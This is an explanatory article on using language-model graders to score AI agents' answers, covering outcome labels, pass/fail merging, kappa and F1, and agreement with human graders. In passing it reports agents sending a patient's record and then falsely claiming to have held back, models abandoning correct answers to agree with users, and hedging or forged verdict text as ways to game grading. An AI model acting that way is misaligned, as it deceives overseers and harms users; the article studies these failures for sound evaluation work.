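# Automatic graders for AI agents' answers: outcome labels, merging them into pass or fail, and agreement with human grading

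## How a language model grades an agent's answer

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a browser or a code interpreter. To measure how good an agent is, researchers give it a benchmark, a set of tasks whose answers they already know, and count how many it gets right. Counting is difficult because agents answer in their own words and at their own length, so researchers often use a second language model to grade the answers. This grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct, and returns a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, including everything it did and wrote along the way. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for the attempt and "transcript"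 for its record.

### String matching and human graders

The simplest grader is a line of code that checks whether two strings are identical. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. A string comparison is enough if that set has one member, but in ordinary language people can phrase the same answer in more ways than anyone could list. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". An exact comparison would reject both. Looser rules, such as searching for a key phrase anywhere in the response, can accept wrong answers, because a search for "the FBI" also matches "it was not the FBI".

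Automatic scorers can also reject correct numerical answers. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, note that the default scorer of one data-science benchmark treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers. They had an agent work on 153 data-analysis tasks with numerical answers, and a human grader judged 72 of its answers correct. A script that took the last number in the output and allowed a 2% tolerance recognised 19 of the 72. A more careful script, which first looked for the passage most likely to hold the answer, recognised 62. When a language model reread the answers this script had marked wrong, the total rose to 70. None of the three methods passed a wrong answer. The human labels came from one annotator who could see the automated grades during a first pass, so the figure of 70 may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, but that can hardly explain the gap between 19 and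 70.

People can judge answers correctly despite all these differences of wording, but they are slow. Chandak and colleagues' annotators, who graded answers to science and general-knowledge questions, used web search and calculators and spent more than a minute per response on average. One recent benchmark of web-browsing agents, covered in detail in the next part, produced 3,384 responses in its main comparison of models and search tools. Grading them at a minute each would take over 56 hours, and each new model tested would add more responses to grade. *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also attributes the spread of automated grading to the fact that human grading takes too much time and money for the number of evaluations researchers now run.

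Some teams combine exact string matching with a more flexible language model grader. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks a search agent's answer with an exact string match and sends it to a language model only if the match fails. This saves money, and it also means the model can only add credit, because it never grades the answers that matched.

### From the run to the label

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompts in full, so readers can follow a question all the way to its label. The benchmark has 423 questions in 13 languages, each with one short answer that is hard to find on the open web. One German question starts from a video in which a YouTuber drives through a city in the truck game ETS2 and remarks that the developers got a speed-limit sign right but the pavement wrong. At the real location, a bank stands a few metres back on the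 left. The question asks which of the bank's continuing operations had the second-highest operating profit, according to its remuneration report for 2010. The reference answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank".

The agent may take up to 25 steps of searching and reading. Under its instructions, the final response should contain a brief explanation, an "exact answer" as short as possible, and a confidence between 0 and 100%. If the agent reaches the limit without answering, it receives one more message with instructions to stop using tools and give its best answer from what it has already gathered. This affects the grading because a run that would otherwise have ended without an answer now produces one, quite possibly a guess.

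Suppose (the response is made up, the question and prompts are real) that the agent ends with the exact answer "Wealth Management and Swiss Bank". A string match would reject it over the ampersand. The grading software instead takes the agent's complete response out of the run and places it in a fresh prompt together with the question and the accepted reference answers. The searches that led to the response stay behind. The prompt tells the grader to rely only on the reference answer and to attend only to meaningful differences. It asks for a reply in four fields:

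- the final answer extracted from the response, or "None" if there is no exact answer
- the reasoning on whether that answer matches the reference
- "correct: yes" or "correct: no"
- the confidence that the agent stated

For the hypothetical response, the grader should extract the phrase, note that only the ampersand differs, and return "yes". If the agent had instead answered "Investment Bank" or written that it could not find the video, the grader should return "no". In the case of the missing video, the first field would read "None".

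In the last step, a program searches the grader's reply for the verdict and records it. Some replies contain no readable verdict, so the evaluation needs a rule, set in advance, for handling them. Aji and colleagues count the agent's response as incorrect. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework on which they ran most of their tests, by default leaves the response unscored and excludes it from the average, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for the framework. With one correct response, one incorrect response and one unreadable verdict, the first rule gives an accuracy of one third and the second gives one half.

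Parsing can also go wrong because an agent's response could contain a phrase that looks like a verdict, which the grader might repeat while reasoning. UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the manual for Inspect's built-in graders, describes two defences. The program accepts only the last grade in the grader's reply. The markers around the agent's response also contain a random code, generated after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot forge them. The manual also warns that graders usually run with some randomness, so the grade of a borderline answer can change if it is graded again.

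The reference answer is the most important part of the prompt. Without it, the grader would have to find the correct answer itself, which for the German question means locating the video, the street and the report. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker could establish which answers were correct. On an agreement score where 1 is perfect, the model DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that if the reference list omits an acceptable answer, the grader tends to mark that answer down.

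Grading prompts vary a good deal between projects. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) gets the question, the reference and the predicted answer, and must reply with a single letter, one of which is for responses that make no real attempt. Projects also use different models as graders. Aji and colleagues had each model grade its own responses, then checked for favouritism by grading all 3,384 again with three fixed models. Each of the three agreed with the original verdicts on at least 98.7% of responses, and overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points. The choice of grader seems to matter little for short, unambiguous answers, though agreement between models would not reveal a mistake that they all share.

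### Checking the grader against people

To catch such mistakes, researchers have people label a sample of responses by hand, then compare their labels with the grader's in a table. In careful checks, the people work blind, without seeing the grader's verdicts first. The table below comes from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), in which a language model and human raters both graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. These are single answers rather than the results of long agent runs, but the table has the same form for both. The paper's percentages are restated here per 1,000 answers.

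| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 612 | 9 | 621 |
| Grader: incorrect | 108 | 271 | 379 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Every common measure of a grader is calculated from these four cells. The grader rejected 108 right answers (false negatives) and passed 9 wrong ones (false positives).

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | share of all answers with the same label from both | 883 / 1,000 = 88.3% |
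| Sensitivity (recall) | share of truly correct answers that the grader marks correct | 612 / 720 = 85.0% |
| Specificity | share of truly incorrect answers that the grader marks incorrect | 271 / 280 = 96.8% |
| Precision | share of the grader's "correct" verdicts that are right | 612 / 621 = 98.6% |

"Truly" here means "according to the people", and the figures depend heavily on the assumption that the people are right. By these figures, the grader is strict. It almost never passes a wrong answer, but it fails about one right answer in seven. *Beyond Case Law* gives the example of an answer that fits the facts but is underspecified, which a human rater may accept and the grader may reject. *LazyMem* (2026), which checked graders on questions about long conversations, found another cause. The grader sometimes disregarded a right answer when the response followed it with a cautious remark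 such as "no exact date is given".

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a grader has a high F1 only if both are high. In the table, F1 is 0.913 for the label "correct" and 0.822 when "incorrect" is treated as the label to detect. Macro F1 is the average of F1 over the labels, here 0.868. Each label has equal weight, so poor performance on a rare label lowers macro F1 as much as poor performance on a common one.

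None of these measures allows for luck. Two people who labelled answers by tossing coins would still agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a made-up example, two raters label the same 100 answers. Both mark 45 of them "correct" and another 45 "not correct". They disagree on the other ten, with each rater marking five of those "correct". Observed agreement is 90%. Each rater has marked 50 answers "correct" and 50 "not correct", so if their labels were independent, they would be expected to agree on "correct" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of answers and on "not correct" for another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which is four fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means that the raters agreed only as often as expected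 by chance, and a negative kappa means that they agreed less often.

On the legal answers, where both the grader and the people chose "correct" more than half the time, chance agreement is 55.3% and kappa is 0.74. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to write programs that look for flaws in code, reports the same calculation for its grader, using blind human labels. The grader and the majority of the human annotators agreed on 92.67% of 600 decisions. Chance agreement was 50.60%, which gives a kappa of 0.852.

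The formula also works with more than two labels. Chance agreement is then the sum, over all labels, of the fraction of items the first rater gave that label times the fraction the second rater gave it. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) gives an example with 200 pairs of parents, where each parent chose one of three descriptions for their eldest child. Fathers and mothers agreed 70% of the time and would have agreed 41% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.492. Reports on graders also use two related measures. Scott's pi, which gave the 0.72 and 0.98 above, calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled label frequencies, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more raters.

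### Two disputes

Evaluators disagree about two matters that the procedure leaves open. One is how many labels the grader should have. Aji and colleagues also tested the model Gemini 3.7 Flash inside OWL, a framework in which several agents divide up a task. Of 423 runs, 93 broke down before they could be scored, mostly because a step timed out or the budget ran out. Of the rest, 75 were correct. Accuracy is 17.73% if the breakdowns count as incorrect, as they do in Aji and colleagues' main results, and 22.73% if they are left out. Some evaluators would give such runs their own label, so that a grader distinguishes correct, wrong, stalled and abstained. Others think pass or fail is enough, because an agent that gives no correct answer has failed, whatever the reason.

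The other dispute is about how much agreement with human graders proves. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, checked its grader on 100 sampled runs and found 97.0% agreement with humans on whether the task had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.94. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, reported 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.709. Researchers cite such figures as grounds for trusting the grader on runs that nobody has labelled. Sceptics reply that the figures depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the sample, and that human graders make mistakes too. The figures also depend on how the first dispute is settled, because merging two labels before comparing the grader with humans removes every disagreement between those labels from the count.

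## The case for four labels: correct, wrong, stalled, abstained

An agent can fail to answer correctly in several ways. It may give a false answer that the user believes. It may admit that it could not find the answer, so the user knows to look elsewhere. Or it may return nothing usable, such as an empty reply, half a sentence or a promise to keep searching. A pass-or-fail grader records each of these as "not correct". Supporters of four labels want the grader to keep them apart, because a false answer usually does more harm than no answer and because developers have to fix each failure differently.

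The four labels are not an established standard. None of the studies described below uses exactly these four, but several use similar sets, and their results show what an evaluator loses by merging labels.

### Definitions and hard cases

The sample responses below are made up. They answer the German question from the previous part, whose reference answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank".

| Label | Meaning | Sample final response |
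|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent commits to an answer that matches the reference. | "Exact answer: Wealth Management and Swiss Bank" |
| Wrong | The agent commits to an answer that does not match the reference. | "Exact answer: Investment Bank" |
| Stalled | The run ends with neither an answer nor a decision not to answer. | "I have found the street. Next I will open the remuneration report." |
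| Abstained | The agent says that it will not or cannot answer. | "I could not find the video, so I cannot tell which bank this is." |

Many real responses are less tidy than these, so the grader needs a fixed order of decisions:

1. Find the agent's final position. If the agent names an answer and later withdraws it, only the later statement counts.
2. If the final position offers an answer, compare it with the reference and choose "correct" or "wrong", however unsure the agent sounds.
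3. If it offers no answer, but the agent declines to give one or asks the user for missing information, choose "abstained".
4. Otherwise, choose "stalled".

Under this order, a hedged guess is still an answer. "Probably Wealth Management & Swiss Bank, but I would want to check" is graded correct, and the same sentence about the Investment Bank is graded wrong. If a hedge excused a wrong guess, agents could avoid every penalty by hedging every answer. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats hedged answers similarly, and one of its examples of a correct answer names both of Barack Obama's daughters but adds that the speaker is not sure.

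A reply that gives several answers is harder to classify. An agent that replies "either Wealth Management & Swiss Bank or Investment Bank" has neither chosen an answer nor declined to give one. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put such replies in a category named "no single answer". With only four labels, "wrong" is probably the best choice, because the agent has submitted a list as its answer and the list does not match the reference. If such lists counted as stalled, an agent could avoid the penalty for errors by naming every division of the bank.

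A clarifying question counts as abstaining. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention as an explicit refusal or a request for clarification at the end of the run, and excludes agents that silently halt partway through. An agent that asks "Do you mean the group's report or the Swiss subsidiary's?" has noticed missing information and told the user what to supply. If the agent also gives an answer, the grader judges that answer under step 2.

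A promise to continue is a stall, even if the agent describes a lot of useful progress, because the run is over and the promised step will never happen. The label for a cut-off reply depends on what came before the cut. If the agent had already written its "exact answer" line, the grader can judge that line. If the text stops in the middle of a search plan, the run has stalled. Graders should take extra care with reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, because a candidate answer in unfinished working is not yet a commitment.

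### From SimpleQA's three labels to four

The idea of separating errors from non-answers predates today's agents. In 2024 Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with a grading prompt that offers three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Researchers still reuse the prompt, and its third label lets them see whether a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

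A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Stalled | 0 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy over all tasks | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy among answers given | 40 / 100 = 40% | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| Score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers | 40 − 60 = −20 | 40 − 10 = +30 |

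The two agents have the same pass rate. But when agent B gives an answer, a user can expect it to be right four times out of five, while an answer from agent A is more likely to be wrong than right.

The size of the penalty should depend on how costly an error is. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tests a rule by Adam Kalai and colleagues that makes the choice explicit. The evaluator picks a threshold t and puts it in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. On an equivalent scale, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then expects to gain

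p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

by answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives the one-point penalty in the table. At 0.75 each wrong answer costs three points, and the totals become −140 for agent A and +10 for agent B. Under pass-or-fail grading the penalty is zero, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

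Three labels are enough for all of these calculations, as long as a stall deserves the same score as an abstention. An evaluator who uses SimpleQA's "not attempted" label has to score them the same, because the label covers both agent B's 20 stalls and its 30 abstentions. But an abstention is scored above an error because the agent has recognised its limits and told the user, and a stalled agent has done neither. An evaluator who considers a stall as bad as a wrong answer would give agent B 40 − 10 − 20 = +10 instead of +30, but couldn't calculate this from a report that lists 50 tasks as "not attempted". Agent B's developer would also want separate counts, because the stalls call for a larger budget or better stopping behaviour, while the abstentions call for better search, or for no change if the questions have no findable answer.

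### What merged labels hide

In some of Moon's results, scores depended on this choice. Moon gave open models short factual questions, with Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt. A language model graded the replies with SimpleQA's prompt, and Moon counted "not attempted" as abstention. Moon also counted a reply as an abstention if a reasoning model reached its token limit (a cap on output length) before it finished thinking.

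One such model, OLMo 3 Think, replied to 100 questions. At a threshold of 0.75, 35 of its replies counted as abstentions, and 17 of those were unfinished. When the prompt contained no scoring rule, 18 of the 21 replies counted as abstentions were unfinished. The model's average score at 0.75 was −0.43 per question. If Moon had counted the unfinished replies as wrong, the average would have been −0.94, because the model would have lost three points for each of the 17.

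At the same threshold, an intermediate version of another model, SmolLM3, hit a 256-token limit on 99% of its replies but still scored +0.158. All 12 of the model versions in Moon's main comparison scored below zero, from −1.08 to −0.23. Moon attributes the positive score to cut-off replies that the grader labelled as abstentions. A leaderboard that showed only this score would rank the SmolLM3 version above all 12, even though it hardly ever finished a reply.

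These are extreme cases. For eight of the 12 main versions, fewer than 2% of replies reached the limit, and counting those replies as wrong rather than as abstentions changed the score by at most 0.05. A fourth label matters most when stalls are common, and an evaluator has to count stalls to know how common they are.

Pagadala and colleagues began with a merged label and then took it apart. They gave four open models questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents. In one experiment the models had no search tools. The researchers varied which passages the models received, and in most conditions they placed a wrong answer in the conversation beforehand. Their grader had one label, "abstains or invalid", for every response that did not commit to an answer. Because this mixed outcomes with different meanings, they later divided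 it with a rule that checks three conditions in order:

- failure, if the generation or the grading broke down, or the reply reached its length cap without an answer line
- abstention, if the answer line states that the model cannot answer
- no single answer, for everything else

Of 26,665 responses, 5,048 fell under the merged label, and 4,509 of those (89%) were abstentions. The merged label is therefore a fair measure of abstention overall, but it is badly misleading for one model. When Qwen3.5 had no passages to read, 16.4% of its responses fell under the merged label, but only 2.0% were abstentions. Another 11.0% were failures, mostly replies that hit the length cap, and the remaining 3.4% gave no single answer. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss abstained in 29.0% of responses and had almost no failures. It therefore abstained more than 14 times as often as Qwen3.5, though the merged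 label would suggest only about twice as often.

The experiment also gives a reason to separate wrong answers from abstentions. In one condition, the passages contained the right answer, but the user insisted on a wrong one. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for the model Nemotron and by 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 383 questions that Nemotron had answered correctly without pressure, it failed 179 under pressure, and on 166 of those 179 it repeated the user's wrong answer. Gpt-oss had answered 468 correctly without pressure, and under pressure it abstained on 34 of them and repeated the wrong answer on 19. Judged by accuracy alone, the two models would seem to have the same problem to different degrees. These figures call for some caution because people did not independently check the labels, and a model that merely refused to confirm the user's claim could count as abstaining.

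Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found a similar difference between two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They let each model answer a trivia question and then challenged it with a message such as "Are you sure?". Their grader could return correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear, the closest set to the four labels among these studies. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%, so they look almost equally easy to mislead. But Llama also dropped its answer without giving a new one in 8.2% of cases, against 1.4% for Qwen. A single rate for "gave up the correct answer" would be 43.2% for Qwen and 51.4% for Llama, which would make Llama look noticeably more likely to adopt false answers, although most of the gap comes from cases in which it ended up with no answer.

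The same experiment shows why the decision order starts with the model's final position. The models often mentioned the correct answer while abandoning it, as in "it's not Mars, it's Venus", so string matching underestimated how often they abandoned it by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

For agents that act as well as answer, AGENTABSTAIN has the most direct evidence. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task is safe to carry out, and the other contains a reason not to, such as an instruction to send "the patient's record" without saying which patient. Across 17 models, agents explicitly abstained in 59.9% of the runs that called for it. The remaining runs were a mixture:

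- In 19.7%, the agent went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 17.8%, it took no critical action, such as sending the record, but did not tell the user about the problem either.
- In 2.6%, it took the critical action and then claimed to have held back.

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that did nothing would get the same grade as one that sent a patient's record to the wrong person and denied it. Silent halts were also more common in some models than others, reaching 37.6% for Kimi K2.5. But when Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave silent halts partial credit, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Here the extra label is more useful for deciding what to fix than for ranking models.

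A high abstention rate is not good in itself. Moon found that adding a line telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate changed by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording rather than to the threshold. An evaluator therefore has to read the number of abstentions together with the numbers of correct and wrong answers.

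### Whether graders can tell the labels apart

Extra labels are only useful if the grader assigns them reliably. To check this, Moon labelled 300 replies blind. A separate language model labelled the same replies, and Moon settled the eight disagreements between the two sets. On the 240 replies drawn at random, the grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. A simple program that looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence matched 83.8%. On the other 60, where the grader and the program had disagreed, the grader matched 86.7% of the final labels and the program 10.0%.

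This is good evidence that a language model can apply SimpleQA's three labels, but it doesn't test the boundary between stalled and abstained, because both fell under the same label. A further breakdown suggests that this boundary needs attention. At a threshold of 0.75, the grader counted about a fifth of all replies from the 12 main versions as abstentions. Well over a third of those had no recognisable refusal in the first sentence. Some of these replies may decline later, but others stop without declining. For the released version of OLMo 3, about a quarter of the replies with no recognisable refusal in the first sentence had reached the token limit.

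Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave their grader an easier task, a single yes-or-no question about whether the agent had abstained. Three people labelled 200 responses, and the grader differed from the majority on only four, each time marking an abstention where the majority had not. Because all three had co-written the paper, the team repeated the check with three outsiders and 80 new responses. The grader differed from the majority on two, one in each direction. It had some help, because its prompt stated whether the task called for acting or abstaining, with a warning that this information might be wrong.

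The *Over-Searching* study reports a less favourable result. A human annotator and the grader agreed on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the grader labelled the response an abstention. With one annotator, it is hard to know which label was right. But as in AGENTABSTAIN's first check, the errors lean towards too many abstentions, which makes agents look more careful than they are. A grading prompt that defines "stalled" would give the grader another label for vague or unfinished replies. None of these studies tried this, so it is unknown whether it would reduce the errors.

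More labels also create practical problems. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first graded run, the results were 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, because the program that read the verdicts searched for the word "correct", which also occurs inside "incorrect". They noticed the mistake because a small model could not plausibly have made no errors. Rare labels can also show misleading patterns. In their pilot, all five cases of an abandoned correct answer followed the same kind of challenge, the claim that everyone else disagreed, but the pattern disappeared with more questions. Explaining a label that occurs in 1% or 2% of runs requires a much larger sample than measuring overall accuracy.

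### Step limits

The main objection to a "stalled" label is that it may describe the evaluation more than the agent. Evaluators choose how many steps an agent may take, and an agent that stalls after 20 steps might have answered after 40. Liu, Zhang and colleagues accept a version of this argument and leave runs that reach their 30-turn limit out of the accuracy figures, because the agent never clearly decided to act or abstain. They excluded only 83 runs across all the models, 77 of them because of the turn limit, and counting all 83 as failures left the ranking almost unchanged. But a tight limit can have a far larger effect, as SmolLM3's 256-token cap shows.

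But a limit cannot explain why two agents under the same limit behave so differently. In another of Pagadala and colleagues' experiments, Nemotron and Qwen3.5 worked as search agents with up to 20 rounds of tool use. In some runs, the researchers put a passage that settled the question into the agent's initial instructions, so it had no need to search. In 19 of 51 such runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit, then returned nothing when asked for a final answer without tools. Qwen3.5 had only one comparable failure. Nemotron was able to use the passages. Given the same passages and questions but no search tools, it answered 89% correctly, and when it gave a readable answer as a search agent, 21 of 26 were correct. Its problem was that it didn't stop searching, and more rounds would probably not have fixed that.

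Some of Nemotron's apparent stalls were scoring errors. Across all conditions, the scoring program found no answer in 118 of Nemotron's 203 completed runs, but 23 of those contained an answer line in bold type, which the program did not recognise. A language model grader that reads the whole response should be able to catch such cases.

Research on reasoning models also suggests that stalling depends partly on the model. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models 1,000 mathematics problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Each model could write up to 10,000 tokens and was told to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The researchers sorted the responses into correct abstention, hallucinated answer and "cognitive fixation", meaning that the response reached no conclusion within the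 token limit. In these last cases, the models often repeated the same reasoning, sometimes after noticing that information was missing. Under the same limit, larger models tended to do this less.

The researchers then interrupted the fixated responses at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases, the model could correctly abstain at one of these points. Because a model might abstain by luck, they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and a high proportion of the explanations were right. They then built a method that detects signs that the model has recognised an unanswerable problem and prompts it to abstain. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the five models, the abstention rate on such problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while the average response shrank from 5,088 tokens to 2,419. If the limit had been the main cause of the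 stalls, the model should have needed more tokens to abstain.

These were mathematics problems without tools, whereas an agent on the open web may well run out of steps while making real progress. Its stall rate depends on both the agent and the step limit, so evaluators should publish the limit next to the rate and avoid comparing rates from runs with different limits. They should also not label runs as stalled when they fail for technical reasons, such as a server outage, or should repeat those runs. A separate label also lets evaluators test the objection by rerunning the stalled tasks with a higher limit and counting how many become correct, wrong or abstained. If the runs are only marked "not correct", evaluators can't tell which ones are worth repeating.

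## The case for a single pass-or-fail verdict

Evaluators who prefer a single verdict accept that agents fail in different ways, but argue that somebody eventually has to decide whether an answer was good enough, so the grader may as well decide it directly. A leaderboard ranks agents by one number, and some training methods count successes. *CodeTool* (2025), for example, rates each step of a tool-using task by sampling several continuations from it and calculating the fraction that succeed, which requires counting each continuation as a success or a failure, however many labels the grader has.

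Supporters of a single verdict also expect fewer grading errors, because a pass-or-fail rule has only one boundary for people and automatic graders to agree on. Each extra label adds another boundary, and borderline cases tend to collect under a middle label such as "partly correct" or "unsure".

### Partial credit in ResearchRubrics

The most direct evidence comes from Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 requests, and experts wrote between 20 and 43 criteria for each, 2,593 in total. A criterion for a report on a medical treatment might be that it mentions side effects. The grader marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Criteria have weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for flaws, and the report's score is

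sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a request has two criteria, with weights 5 and 3. A report that satisfies the first and partially satisfies the second scores (5 + 1.5) / 8 = 81% if partial satisfaction earns half credit, and 5 / 8 = 63% if it counts as failure.

Nine experts labeled 303 reports by three commercial systems, and three language models graded the same reports. Sharma and colleagues calculated macro F1 twice, once with all three levels and once with "partially satisfied" merged into "not satisfied". The ranges below cover the three systems.

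| Grader | Macro F1, three levels | Macro F1, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.538–0.553 | 0.717–0.732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.527–0.532 | 0.718–0.742 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.557–0.567 | 0.721–0.760 |

Without partial credit, macro F1 was 16 to 22 points higher for every combination of grader and system, and the ranking of the systems did not change. Google's system scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

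Three systems are too few to settle the point about discriminative power. The higher F1 comes from merging existing labels, so it doesn't show that people would grade more consistently if they used a yes-or-no rule from the start. The wording of the criteria mattered about as much as the number of levels. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points.

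"Partially satisfied" also differs from "stalled" and "abstained" because it describes a degree of success. A grader has to decide how much coverage of side effects is enough, whereas "I could not find the video" is usually easy to recognise as an abstention. Moon's check of SimpleQA's three labels found a kappa of 0.95, which suggests that a third label can be reliable if it describes a distinct kind of outcome.

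Research on numerical scores gives only limited support for a pass-or-fail verdict. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 graduate students and several language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale, which fits the idea that fine distinctions add noise. But the experiment didn't test a yes-or-no scale, and raters could use fractions, so even the 0–5 scale had far more than two levels.

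### The "unsure" label for tool-using agents

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolBench, a set of tasks for agents that call real web services. Its grader, ToolEval, had ChatGPT label each run as pass, fail or unsure rather than compare it with a fixed reference solution, because the services change and a task may have endless valid solutions. "Unsure" meant the grader could not tell from the final answer whether the agent had done what the user asked. To reduce noise, ToolEval graded each run at least four times and took the majority verdict. Qin and colleagues had people label runs by three agents on 300 tasks each, and report 87.1% agreement with ToolEval on the pass rate.

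ToolEval passed agents that solved the task, and also agents that gave up after extensively trying all the available services and receiving nothing useful. It therefore merged justified abstentions with successes, while most pass-or-fail graders merge them with failures. Evaluators who choose two labels still have to decide which label abstentions get.

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran ToolBench months later and got noticeably lower pass rates. Part of the problem was that many web services had stopped working, but the grading was also unstable. They report that the grader judged both whether the task was solvable and whether the answer solved it. A task judged unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the agent answered. If the grader judged the task solvable but was unsure about the answer, the software chose pass or fail at random. If the grader was unsure whether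 the task was solvable, the run passed if the answer solved it, and otherwise the software again chose at random.

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 tasks with two strategies, running each strategy three times. With chain of thought, the agent follows a single line of reasoning, and with depth-first search, it can back up and try another.

| Per run of 200 tasks | Chain of thought | Depth-first search |
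|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged unsolvable | 23–40 | 54–68 |
| Tasks judged unsure | 6–9 | 14–19 |
| Answers judged solved | 16–20 | 17–22 |
| Answers judged unsure | 10–13 | 16–21 |
| Pass rate | 31.5–37.5% | 46.5–55.0% |

Depth-first search solved hardly any more tasks than the other strategy, although its pass rate was much higher. Both strategies were tested on the same 200 tasks, so the number of unsolvable ones should have been the same. But on average the grader labelled about 30 more of them unsolvable under depth-first search, which would add 15 percentage points to its pass rate and account for most of the gap. The random choices were a smaller source of error, since even 40 coin tosses among 200 tasks would typically shift the pass rate by only one or two points.

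To fix this, Guo and colleagues had three language models judge in advance which tasks were solvable, and kept a fixed set of 765 of the 1,100. They also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader. The grader could still label an answer "Unsure", but such answers now received a fixed score instead of a random one.

The paper lists the labels as solved, unsolved and unsure, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 "respectively", which would give a failed answer more credit than an uncertain one. The last two scores are almost certainly swapped, so that unsure earns 0.5 and unsolved earns 0, although *CodeTool* repeats the original order. In one group of tasks, an agent scored only 25.2%. If each unsolved answer had earned half a point, the grader would have had to label at least 49% of the answers unsure to produce a score that low. In the earlier test, the older grader labelled 5% to 11% of answers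 unsure.

On 50 answers that three people had labelled, the new grader was right only 74% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo and 68% with GPT-3.5. *CodeTool* also found the revised grading unstable, because different grader models had different standards for how fully an answer must resolve the request. It kept all three labels but defined them more clearly, and reports that this made the grading much more stable.

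Others removed the uncertain cases. *EcoAct* (2024) adopts a method from Du and colleagues, who reviewed the tasks by hand, kept only the solvable ones and calculated the pass rate as solved / (solved + unsolved). Suppose a grader labels 40 of 100 tasks unsolvable and the agent solves 15 of the other 60. The pass rate is 55% if unsolvable tasks count as passes and 25% if they are excluded.

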